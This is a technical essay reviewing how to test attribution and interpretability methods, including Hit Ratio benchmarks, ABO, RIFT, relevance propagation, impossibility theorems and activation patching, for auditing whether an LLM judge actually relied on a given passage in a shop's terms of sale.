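*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested seven existing attribution methods on prompts that hid one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'". Instructions came before the text, and a question about the password came after it. The password and place were made up, so the model could not know the answer from its training. Zhang and colleagues first checked that the model answered correctly, then had each method score every token for its influence on the output "Yin". They placed the sentence at depths from 10% to 90% of the text and averaged the results.

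Their measure is the Hit Ratio:

$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score on the instructions, password sentence and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and AtMan changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output. The last row gives results for Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). The last two columns, calculated from the published ratios, show the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

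| Method | Hit Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit Ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B only up to 4,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, they used Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the best existing method assigned about 94% of its score to irrelevant text for both models. In the example they show, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

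#### How much of the fall is dilution

AT2's Hit Ratio falls in longer prompts because they contain more irrelevant text, though Zhang and colleagues describe the fall as a collapse in accuracy. Each prompt has about 75 relevant tokens at every length, while the number of irrelevant ones grows from about 925 to 3,925. If AT2 had kept giving each relevant token exactly 3.3 times the score of an irrelevant one, its Hit Ratio would have fallen from 21.2% to 6.0%, close to the actual 6.6%. On Mistral-7B, AT2 got better at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones as the prompt grew. It scored relevant tokens 3.3 times as high as irrelevant ones at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as high at 10,000, even as its Hit Ratio fell from 20.4% to 5.6%. Gradient times input did get worse, and at 4,000 tokens it was less useful than giving every token the same score.

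Dilution is still a problem if an auditor sets a fixed pass mark for the passage's share of the total score, just as it is with a minimum attention weight. Comparing the passage with other stretches of text of the same length in the same file would avoid this.

The Hit Ratio is also weak for audits because it counts the instructions and the question as relevant. A method that put its whole score on the question and none on the password sentence would have a perfect Hit Ratio. The shop's auditor wants to know about the 14-day passage in particular, so tests should report the score on the password sentence separately.

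#### Whether the irrelevant text has any influence

The test assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the output. Zhang and colleagues infer this from how they built the prompts rather than measuring it. The irrelevant text contains no password, but its tokens compete with the password sentence for attention, and some may act as attention sinks, which affect the output.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related problem with suppressor variables. These have no statistical link to the answer, but gradients, relevance propagation, Shapley values and several other methods still assign them importance. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading alone contains no information about the signal, but changing it changes the model's output, so a method that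 gives it a high score has described the model correctly.

The irrelevant text in the password test probably has little effect, since the model gave the right answer with it present. But some of the score that Zhang and colleagues count as an error may reflect real influence. Replacing parts of the text and measuring the change in the probability of "Yin" would show how much of the score does.

### Scoring tokens by adding attention

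Zhang and colleagues developed ABO after an experiment in which one prompt contained three contradictory passwords. The model favoured the first. As they increased the bias added to the attention scores of the second message, the probability of that message's password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed.

ABO turns this into an attribution method. It adds a number $\alpha_i$ to every attention score for token *i*, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

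$$L(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term favours biases that make the model's original output *y* more likely. The second is a penalty for each bias, which σ keeps between 0 and 1, so that only useful tokens should end up with large biases. The final biases are the attribution scores. Each output takes 50 to 200 rounds of adjustment, so ABO needs far more computation than a gradient or an attention map.

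Zhang and colleagues report that ABO beats existing methods by 10 to 30%. In the single-word tests, it beat the best existing method in each by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. At 10,000 tokens, ABO still put about 85% of its score on irrelevant text.

Another test deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions correctly using ABO's scores, 36.2% using AT2's and 9.8% using gradient times input. With half gone, accuracy was between 79% and 82% with all three methods. This is better evidence for ABO than the Hit Ratio, because it measures correct answers instead of assuming which text matters. It also shows that AT2 can rank text usefully despite its low Hit Ratio.

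ABO measures the wrong thing for an audit, though, because its scores reflect what extra attention to a token would do, which may differ from what the token did in the original run. Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading the question and manually added attention to the overlooked words. The model then got 45 right, so words that had too little effect in the original run had a large effect once attention was added. Similarly, extra attention to the 14-day passage might make "unsupported" more likely even if the shop's judge had relied on its knowledge of other shops. ABO could then give the passage a high score, resulting in a false pass.

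### Newer tests with known evidence

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, measured the influence of irrelevant words instead of assuming it was zero. Their main prompts, of about 130 to 300 tokens, list records such as "river: M" among filler text and ask for one record's letter. Jin and colleagues replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with another of the same kind and recorded how much the correct letter's score changed relative to an unused letter's. They repeated this with different substitutes, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, so a single substitution is a noisy measure of a token's influence.

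The RIFT method starts from the same links between positions as attention rollout, but uses only the best route from each token to the answer, while rollout adds up all the routes. It gives each link a resistance of 1 divided by its weight, adds the resistances along each route, and scores the token by the inverse of the smallest total. A single link with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so a route with even one weak link gives a low score.

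On 576 new prompts from four models, which included questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT's scores correlated at 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. RIFT beat rollout in every comparison. Rollout mostly ranked tokens by position, with earlier tokens scoring higher. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the number of routes from each token to the answer. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places earlier. This may be why rollout maps vary so little from one sentence to the next.

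RIFT uses only attention weights averaged over heads, so even this crude summary contains a good deal of information about influence. But the evidence comes from models of up to 4 billion parameters and mostly from simple lookups, and the measurements give the size of an effect but not its direction.

Pramanik and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 items, each with an irrelevant story passage, a science passage and a question that the science passage answers. They evaluate an attribution method by subtracting the score it gives the story from the score it gives the relevant words of the science passage. Their method, HETA, combines attention flow, second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. It scored 4.25 to 5.10 on this measure, while rollout scored -0.39 to -0.52. These results should be treated with caution because the measure uses scores that add up to 1, so the difference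 can't exceed 1 when no score is negative. One of the benchmark's examples asks where photosynthesis mainly takes place. A language model may well be able to answer that without the passage, so even a faithful method might give the passage a low score.

### Rankings that depend on the metric

Tests that remove text can underrate methods that concentrate their scores on a few words. Soft-NS, a common metric, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the model's output is preserved. A map that scores every word 0.8 doesn't show which words matter, but it keeps about 80% of the text. A map that gives high scores only to the 15 decisive words in a 100-word text keeps at most 15%.

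*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that this happens in practice. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, higher than all six established methods in the comparison, which got between 0.032 and 0.089. Only the paper's own method got a higher result, 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

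The proposed correction raises every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. For a target of 0.2, α = 7.2 turns each 0.8 in the flat map into 0.2. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under a curve.

After the correction, random scores came last on average on both models tested. But on the companion metric, which removes the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Gradient times input ranked in the top three on both models when the high-scoring words were kept, but did worse than random scores on one model when those words were removed. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5. The published faithfulness results for HETA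 use the uncorrected metrics, so some of its large lead may come from how much text it kept.

#### Inputs the model never saw in training

The correction doesn't solve the validity problem that Madsen and colleagues raised, because these metrics still remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. On one set of yes-or-no questions, removing the high-scoring words changed one model's output 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as blanking the entire input. Removing some of the words should hardly matter more than removing all of them, so the unusual mixture of words and blanks probably also affected the output.

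Replacing a word with another of the same kind, as Jin and colleagues did, should redirect the model's attention less than blanking the word does. Holding the attention weights at their original values while blanking words prevents this redirection, but it tests a model that can't adapt to the change, unlike the one in use.

### Equivalent computations with different scores

Whichever test is used, relevance propagation has the problem that its scores can change with the order in which a model multiplies its inputs, even though the order never changes the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP, a leading set of relevance propagation rules, divides the relevance of a product equally between the two quantities multiplied. If the model computes (2 × 3) ×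 4, the input 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the input 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. To test this on trained networks, You et al. built two image classifiers that compute the same function but multiply their matrices in a different order. The correlation between the two classifiers' attribution scores was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1.0 for both leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. But Integrated Gradients' scores had a correlation of -0.37 with those from leave-one-out, so an invariant method can still be inaccurate.

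These classifiers have no softmax, which in a standard transformer comes between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary changes to a judge's software would alter its map, but it is still a reason for an auditor to record which software produced the scores.

The softmax seems to cause errors of its own. An older set of rules, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the values. The table compares both sets of rules on BERT models that classify film reviews. The deletion gap measures how much better the prediction holds up when words are removed from least to most relevant than when they are removed in the opposite order. A larger gap is better.

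| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Deletion gap, short reviews | Correlation with leave-one-out, long reviews | Deletion gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | -0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | -0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

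On short reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap. Leave-one-out has a smaller gap than either, and on long reviews its gap is less than half of theirs. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word from an intact text, while the deletion test removes more and more words together. The effect of removing one passage from an intact file is closer to what the shop's auditor needs to measure, so the deletion gap would be a poor way to choose a method.

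### A limit on what attribution scores can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can't guarantee a correct answer about how a model's output depends on its inputs. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the standard Shapley method, SHAP, have both properties.

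Suppose a model's only input is the return period in days, and its output is 0 at the baseline of 0 days and 5 at 14 days. A complete attribution method must give the period a score of 5, whatever the model outputs at other values. The score would be the same whether the output stayed flat from 10 to 18 days or rose steeply over that range, so it can't show whether a small change from 14 days would change the output.

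The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. First, the input in question can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor cares about. Second, the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Then any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

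$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the auditor is testing for dependence, the false-pass rate and the false-alarm rate therefore add up to at least 1. The test is then no better than tossing a coin, which gives a sum of exactly 1.

These are worst-case rates over all models that fit the assumptions, so a method might still work well on a particular judge. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on small networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and some other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images.

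Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. That is too broad, because several methods and situations escape it:

- Plain gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change matters.
- For linear models, most methods give correct answers.
- The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as raw attention, AT2 and leave-one-out, although it gives no assurance that they work.
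- Running the model on many altered inputs can answer the question directly. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example with 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that depend on those pixels, with no false passes.

The proof covers continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that it would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. An auditor of text usually has a narrower question than theirs, such as whether changing 14 days to 30 would change a particular verdict, and can answer it by running the evaluator once more on the edited text.

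### Testing a method on the evaluator itself

Published rankings of attribution methods vary with the model, the length of the text and the metric, so an auditor should use planted passages to test the chosen method on the judge under audit.

1. Take several hundred real files and insert a rule about an invented product, with a random return period in each. Vary the file's length and the rule's position. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a similar design, with a new five-character code in every sample and five positions from 10% to 90% of the way through the text.
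2. Write draft replies that match the rule in half the files and contradict it in the other half.
3. Find out which verdicts depended on the rule by changing the return period so that the correct verdict changes, and running the judge again. To see how noisy this is, repeat it with a second value.
4. Use half the files to choose the attribution method, the way of combining its scores and the pass threshold. Record these choices where nobody can alter them.
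5. Apply the threshold once to the other half, and count the false passes and false alarms.

Step 3 is necessary because a correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge used the rule. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) plants random six-digit numbers and keeps only the cases where the model repeats the number correctly. A model is very unlikely to guess a six-digit number, but a judge that ignores the planted rule would choose correctly between "supported" and "unsupported" about half the time.

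Jin and colleagues set a good example for step 4. Before computing any measured effects for their final test, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and the success rule, and stored a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The rule required RIFT to beat three named alternatives on every dataset.

The test also needs verdicts that did not depend on the rule. To show with 95% confidence that the false-pass rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 of them with no false passes. They shouldn't all be easy, because almost any method will give a planted rule about kettles a low score when the reply is about headphones. It is more useful to include cases where the rule is relevant but the judge relied on something else, such as the misleading official record in Shah and colleagues' experiment. An auditor could create such cases by planting a similar record.

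The measured rates will probably be better than those for real files, because a single planted sentence is easy to find. For example, *TokenShapley* (2025) reports that its method scored perfectly at looking up values in a list, but improved precision by only 3.2% on real questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers retrieval, not multi-step reasoning. If the shop's real terms split a rule across two clauses, the auditor should split the planted rules the same way.

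## When relevant evidence gets a low score

A judge can rely on a passage that scores zero in a removal test when the same information is available elsewhere, either in another part of the file or from the judge's training. The score correctly shows that removing the passage changed nothing, but it doesn't show that the judge ignored the passage.

### Two copies of one passage

Suppose the shop's terms give the 14-day rule twice, under "Returns" and again in a list of exceptions. The judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 when the file contains either copy or both, and 0.3 when it contains neither. Removing either copy alone has an effect of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but removing both has an effect of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An auditor who tests one passage at a time would conclude that neither copy mattered.

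Shapley values do better here. Whichever copy comes first raises the probability by 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 0.3. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves more generally that Shapley values split a group's value equally among identical reasoning paths, while leave-one-out can underestimate that value.

Each copy's share shrinks as the number of copies grows. It shrinks faster with the kind of linear model that *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits to the results of random removals, because a copy affects the verdict only when every other copy happens to be removed.

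| Copies in the file | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all | Shapley value of each | Linear score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column assumes the software hides each copy half the time and fits the probabilities directly. ContextCite instead fits log-odds and adds a penalty that can set small scores to exactly zero, so all four copies of a rule might score zero.

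A Shapley value of 0.3 is also ambiguous, because it could belong to a unique passage worth 0.3 or to one of two copies worth 0.6 together. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) illustrates this with two identical models, which both get positive credit although either could replace the other. Some methods are designed to lower the scores of copies. RISE, from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), credits a passage only with what the rest of the context can't supply. This is useful for trimming a long prompt, but in an audit it could push the scores of both copies of the 14-day rule towards zero.

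### How common copies are

Long documents repeat facts often enough to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched documents such as reports, financial filings and slides for every place that establishes the fact needed to answer a question. For 19.5% of questions in their main sample, the fact also appeared outside the passage that the benchmark lists as the evidence. Across both of their samples, the share was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. An AI model annotated the documents, and two people who checked part of its work found copies it had missed, so the true rate may be nearer a third. Many copies were worded differently, and often a sentence restated a value from a chart.

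Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on questions whose supporting fact appeared more than once in the input. Depending on the model, 76 to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered, but only 20 to 53% did when every copy they had found was covered. The single-passage test therefore failed to show that the answer depended on the fact for 41 to 56% of the correct answers. Covering random lines of equal area changed at most about 10% of answers. The percentages are rough because each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, but the effect was large in all four.

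If a fifth of an auditor's files contained copies and half the verdicts on those files behaved this way, removing one passage at a time would give a false alarm for about one verdict in ten.

Covering every copy still doesn't reveal which one the model used. This matters if the copies differ in authority. For example, the shop's auditor may want the verdict to be based on the terms of sale rather than on an old help page that gives the same rule.

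Tests of attribution methods tend to leave out cases where evidence is repeated. DocAttriBench is a benchmark that finds its correct answers by masking one element at a time. Of the questions Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies of the evidence but only 37% of those with copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excluded highly redundant workflows from its main experiment, partly because leave-one-out scores fall to zero in them. Published results for removal-based methods are therefore probably better than they would be on a repetitive contract.

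### When the second copy is in the weights

Now suppose the file gives the rule only once, but the judge learned a similar rule in training. The probability of the correct verdict might be 0.9 with or without the passage, as it was with two written copies. This time the auditor can't remove both versions of the rule, because deleting text doesn't delete what the model has learned.

Under ContextCite's definition of attribution, no part of the context should get credit for a statement the model draws from its training, so relevant evidence can correctly get a low score. Trinh and colleagues object that this makes a low score ambiguous, since irrelevant passages and relevant ones whose content the model learned in training can both score near zero.

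Trinh and colleagues built a benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, to test whether attribution scores can separate these cases. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six supporting passages. Three passages come from a collection used to fine-tune the models, and three from a collection held back from fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined each question's shuffled passages into one document. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had learned much of the material.

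Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the most influential parts. TokenShapley compares the model's internal numbers for the answer with those for each token of the context.

#### Sufficient and necessary passages

They first checked the top-scoring passages on the models before fine-tuning. Let $A$ be the accuracy with the full context, $A_0$ the accuracy with none, $A_k$ the accuracy with only the top *k* passages, and $A_{-k}$ the accuracy with everything except those passages. Then

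$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_k - A_0}{A - A_0}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A - A_{-k}}{A - A_0}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% without context, 90% with all of it, 86% with only the top passage and 82% with everything except that passage. The top passage alone provides 36 of the 40 points gained from the full context, so its sufficiency is 0.9. Removing it loses 8 of those points, so its necessity is 0.2. The passage is nearly enough by itself, but the others can mostly replace it. On both Qwen models, sufficiency was higher than necessity for all four methods. For example, TracLLM's top three passages on Qwen3-32B had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44.

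These ratios work only if the model needs the context. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had at most 3.2 percentage points left to gain, and dividing by such a small number would make both ratios unreliable.

#### Separating context from stored knowledge

Trinh and colleagues then converted each method's scores into labels, assuming that the model already knew any relevant passage with a low score. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. They also measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen new passage ranks above a randomly chosen learned one. It was about 0.5 for every method on the two models they plotted, so the scores carried almost no information about where the knowledge came from.

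This result is less surprising because the label test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context. The model needed none of the six passages, so removing a new one should matter as little as removing a learned one. The scores might work better on questions where the model needs the new passages. But an auditor faces the same situation that Trinh and colleagues tested when the judge can answer without the file.

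Fine-tuning also changed how the passages ranked. On a measure where identical rankings score 1, the rankings before and after fine-tuning scored 0.34 to 0.56, while two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3. The passages were the same and only the model's knowledge had changed, so updating a judge could rearrange its attribution map for an unchanged file.

### Judges that already have an answer

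Judges often don't need the reference answer that an operator supplies. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked judges to rate answers that were known to be correct. The judges gave a high rating (4 or 5 out of 5) 73.3% of the time without seeing the benchmark's reference answer, and 97.5% of the time with it. At least 70.8% of the ratings must therefore have been high both with and without the reference answer. In those cases, a test that removed the reference answer and checked whether the rating stayed high would score it as having no effect, even if the judge had used it.

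Judges may also keep their own answer when the reference contradicts it. Lee and colleagues replaced the right reference with a wrong one and tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. On science questions with random replacements, the judges failed in at least three ways.

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference (should be 100%) | Accepts the answer that matches the original (should be 0%) |
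|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B with reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, although it had accepted 96.3% of the original answers when the reference agreed with them. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the original answer about three-quarters of the time even though the reference contradicted it, which suggests it mostly relied on its training. The small reasoning model usually accepted an answer if either the reference or its training supported it.

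Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy loss on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. In an example from another set of questions, the swapped reference named "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that this was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. The judge had considered the reference and overruled it, so an auditor would be wrong to report that the judge had ignored it.

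#### Safety policies

The rules a judge is supposed to apply can also get a low score. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety policy and had them mark requests as safe or unsafe. Leaving the policy out changed average accuracy by no more than about 0.02, so a removal test would give the policy a score near zero. Either the judges ignored the policy, or they followed it and it happened to match what they had learned in training.

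Alloula and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the policy. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On a set of multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although more than 15% should have changed.

The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. When the policy made only ball sports unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95% of a set of texts about sports and other topics. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the two altered policies. The original labels therefore seem to make the judges apply a boundary they learned in safety training. Accuracy improved with the new labels in eight of ten comparisons, but in one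 it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

New information influenced the judges more when they had no strong prior. A short explanation raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06 on requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Explanations of regional terms, which many of the judges had probably already learned, did not consistently help.

### Finding the reason for a low score

An auditor who gets a low score for the 14-day passage can run four further tests.

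1. Remove every passage that gives the same fact, including those in other words. As a control, remove the same amount of unrelated text. Finding the copies takes some work. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, searching for the key numbers and phrases found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of its hits were real copies. Having a model check each candidate raised that share to 68% but found only 55% of the copies. A wide search followed by a human check is probably the safer choice.
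2. Run the judge without the file, keeping the instructions and the draft reply. "Unsupported" is also the right verdict when there are no terms to support the reply, so a perfect judge would keep that verdict after losing the whole file. The test is more useful for replies that the file does support.
3. Plant an invented rule, as in the test of attribution methods. The judge can't have learned it.
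4. Change a familiar rule so that it contradicts what the judge believes. Asking the judge about the rule beforehand, without the file, reveals what that is.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all copies | The verdict changes, although removing one copy had no effect | The verdict depends on the fact, and one copy is enough |
| Remove all copies | The verdict stays the same | The auditor missed a copy, other text implies the fact, the judge already knew it, or the judge doesn't use it |
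| Run without the file | Replies that the file supports still pass | The judge can reach the verdict without the file, but may have used the file when it had it |
| Run without the file | Those replies now fail | The verdict needs something in the file, though not necessarily this passage |
| Invented rule | Verdicts follow the rule | The judge can use such a passage when it has no answer of its own |
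| Invented rule | Verdicts don't follow it | The judge fails to find or apply the passage, so prior belief is not the main problem |
| Altered familiar rule | Verdicts follow the new rule | The file outweighs the judge's training on this kind of rule |
| Altered familiar rule | Verdicts follow the old rule, although invented rules worked | The judge's training outweighs the file, or the judge missed the change |

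Good results with invented rules don't carry over to familiar ones, because judges rely more on the file when they learned nothing about the rules in training. Even a judge that follows altered rules may have reached its original verdict from memory, since the original rules matched its training. In that case, changing the text can show which source the judge follows when the two conflict, but not which one produced the original verdict.

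## Tracing a verdict inside the evaluator

Editing a file can show whether the judge's verdict depends on it, but not how the edit affects the verdict inside the judge. An auditor who runs the judge on their own machine can trace that effect by altering the judge's internal values during a run. The two main techniques are activation patching and head ablation.

### Two ways to intervene

Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one detail and get different verdicts. Suppose the auditor makes a second copy of the shop's file in which the terms allow 30 days instead of 14. The judge answers "supported" for this copy and "unsupported" for the original. The auditor saves the internal values from the 30-day run, then repeats the 14-day run, replacing some of its values, such as one layer's attention output at the final position, with the saved ones. The later layers run as usual.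 If the result moves towards "supported", the copied values carried information about the return period that can affect the verdict.

Researchers usually report the result as a normalised effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here *X* measures the verdict, for example as the score for "supported" minus the score for "unsupported". The patch copies values from the clean run into the corrupt run. Suppose *X* is 3 in the clean 30-day run and -5 in the corrupt 14-day run, and a patch raises the -5 to 1. The effect is (1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change *X*, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect is above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean result, and negative if it moves *X* in the opposite direction. Effects at different places don't have to add up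 to 1, because a patch in one layer also changes the layers after it.

Head ablation removes one attention head's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how the verdict changes. Madsen and colleagues' objection to blanked-out text applies here too, since a head's output is almost never all zeros. For this reason, some researchers replace the output with the head's average instead.

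### How two judges rate a faulty summary

Vasava and Jiang used both techniques in *Beyond Scores*. Their two judges, Themis and Prometheus, read a news article and a summary of it, then rate the summary from 1 to 5. GPT-4o inserted a single error into each faulty summary. Four types of error affected readability (wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and reordered text) and four affected accuracy (swapped names, changed numbers or dates, mismatched pronouns, and negations or opposites). For each type, Vasava and Jiang drew 200 pairs of clean and faulty summaries and repeated this with three random seeds.

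The error first registered at the altered token, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 0 to 5. Attention then spread the effect of a wrong preposition over the next two or three tokens, while the effect of a swapped name or number stayed on the altered token. In Themis, patching the attention output at the final position, which produces the rating, mattered mainly in layers 13 to 15. Information about the error reached the final position in those layers, and feed-forward blocks in later layers turned it into a rating.

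Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens to find out at which layer the rating was determined. This method takes the numbers at the final position after each layer and applies the model's last step to them, as if the model had stopped there. The five possible ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, for every type of error.

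No single component produced the rating. In Themis, restoring one feed-forward block at the final position recovered an average of about 15% of the gap for blocks from layer 15 onwards, and about 1% for earlier blocks. Vasava and Jiang also ablated each of the 1,024 attention heads in each judge. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected from an even spread across layers. Some lowered the rating and others raised it. Above layer 15, individual heads had almost no effect in either judge, so an attention map averaged over all 32 layers would take half its weights from heads that hardly affected these ratings.

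The pattern also held on a second set of articles with one-sentence summaries. The ratings became readable at the same layers, although the peak in Prometheus's attention effects moved up to layer 16.

Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs whose rating changed, so all of these results show how the judges process errors they detect, not how reliably they detect them. For part of the analysis, they required the expected rating (the average of the five ratings, weighted by probability) to move by at least 0.05. Only about 25 to 40% of the readability pairs and 50 to 70% of the accuracy pairs met this threshold. The formula makes some filter necessary, because if the clean and faulty ratings differed by only 0.01, a random shift of 0.02 would count as an effect of 2. But this method can't trace the errors that judges miss, which are the ones an auditor worries about most.

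These results also don't establish that the judges checked the summary against the article, because every planted error was in the summary and the article stayed the same. A judge might lower its rating without using the article, because a swapped name seems implausible from its training. Vasava and Jiang interpret the attention pattern for names and numbers as retrieval from the article, which is plausible, but a direct test would change the article and leave the summary alone. The shop's auditor would need that test, because the terms of sale play the same role as the article.

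### A shared core and separate output paths

How an evaluator reaches a verdict also depends on the answer format the operator requests. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

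They looked for the cause in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on five judging tasks. For each task they traced a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks that accounts for the verdict. One task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections, too many to patch separately, so they estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in the sender's values between the two runs by the gradient at the receiver. Then they patched the top-ranked connections to check the estimates. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the two verdicts, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

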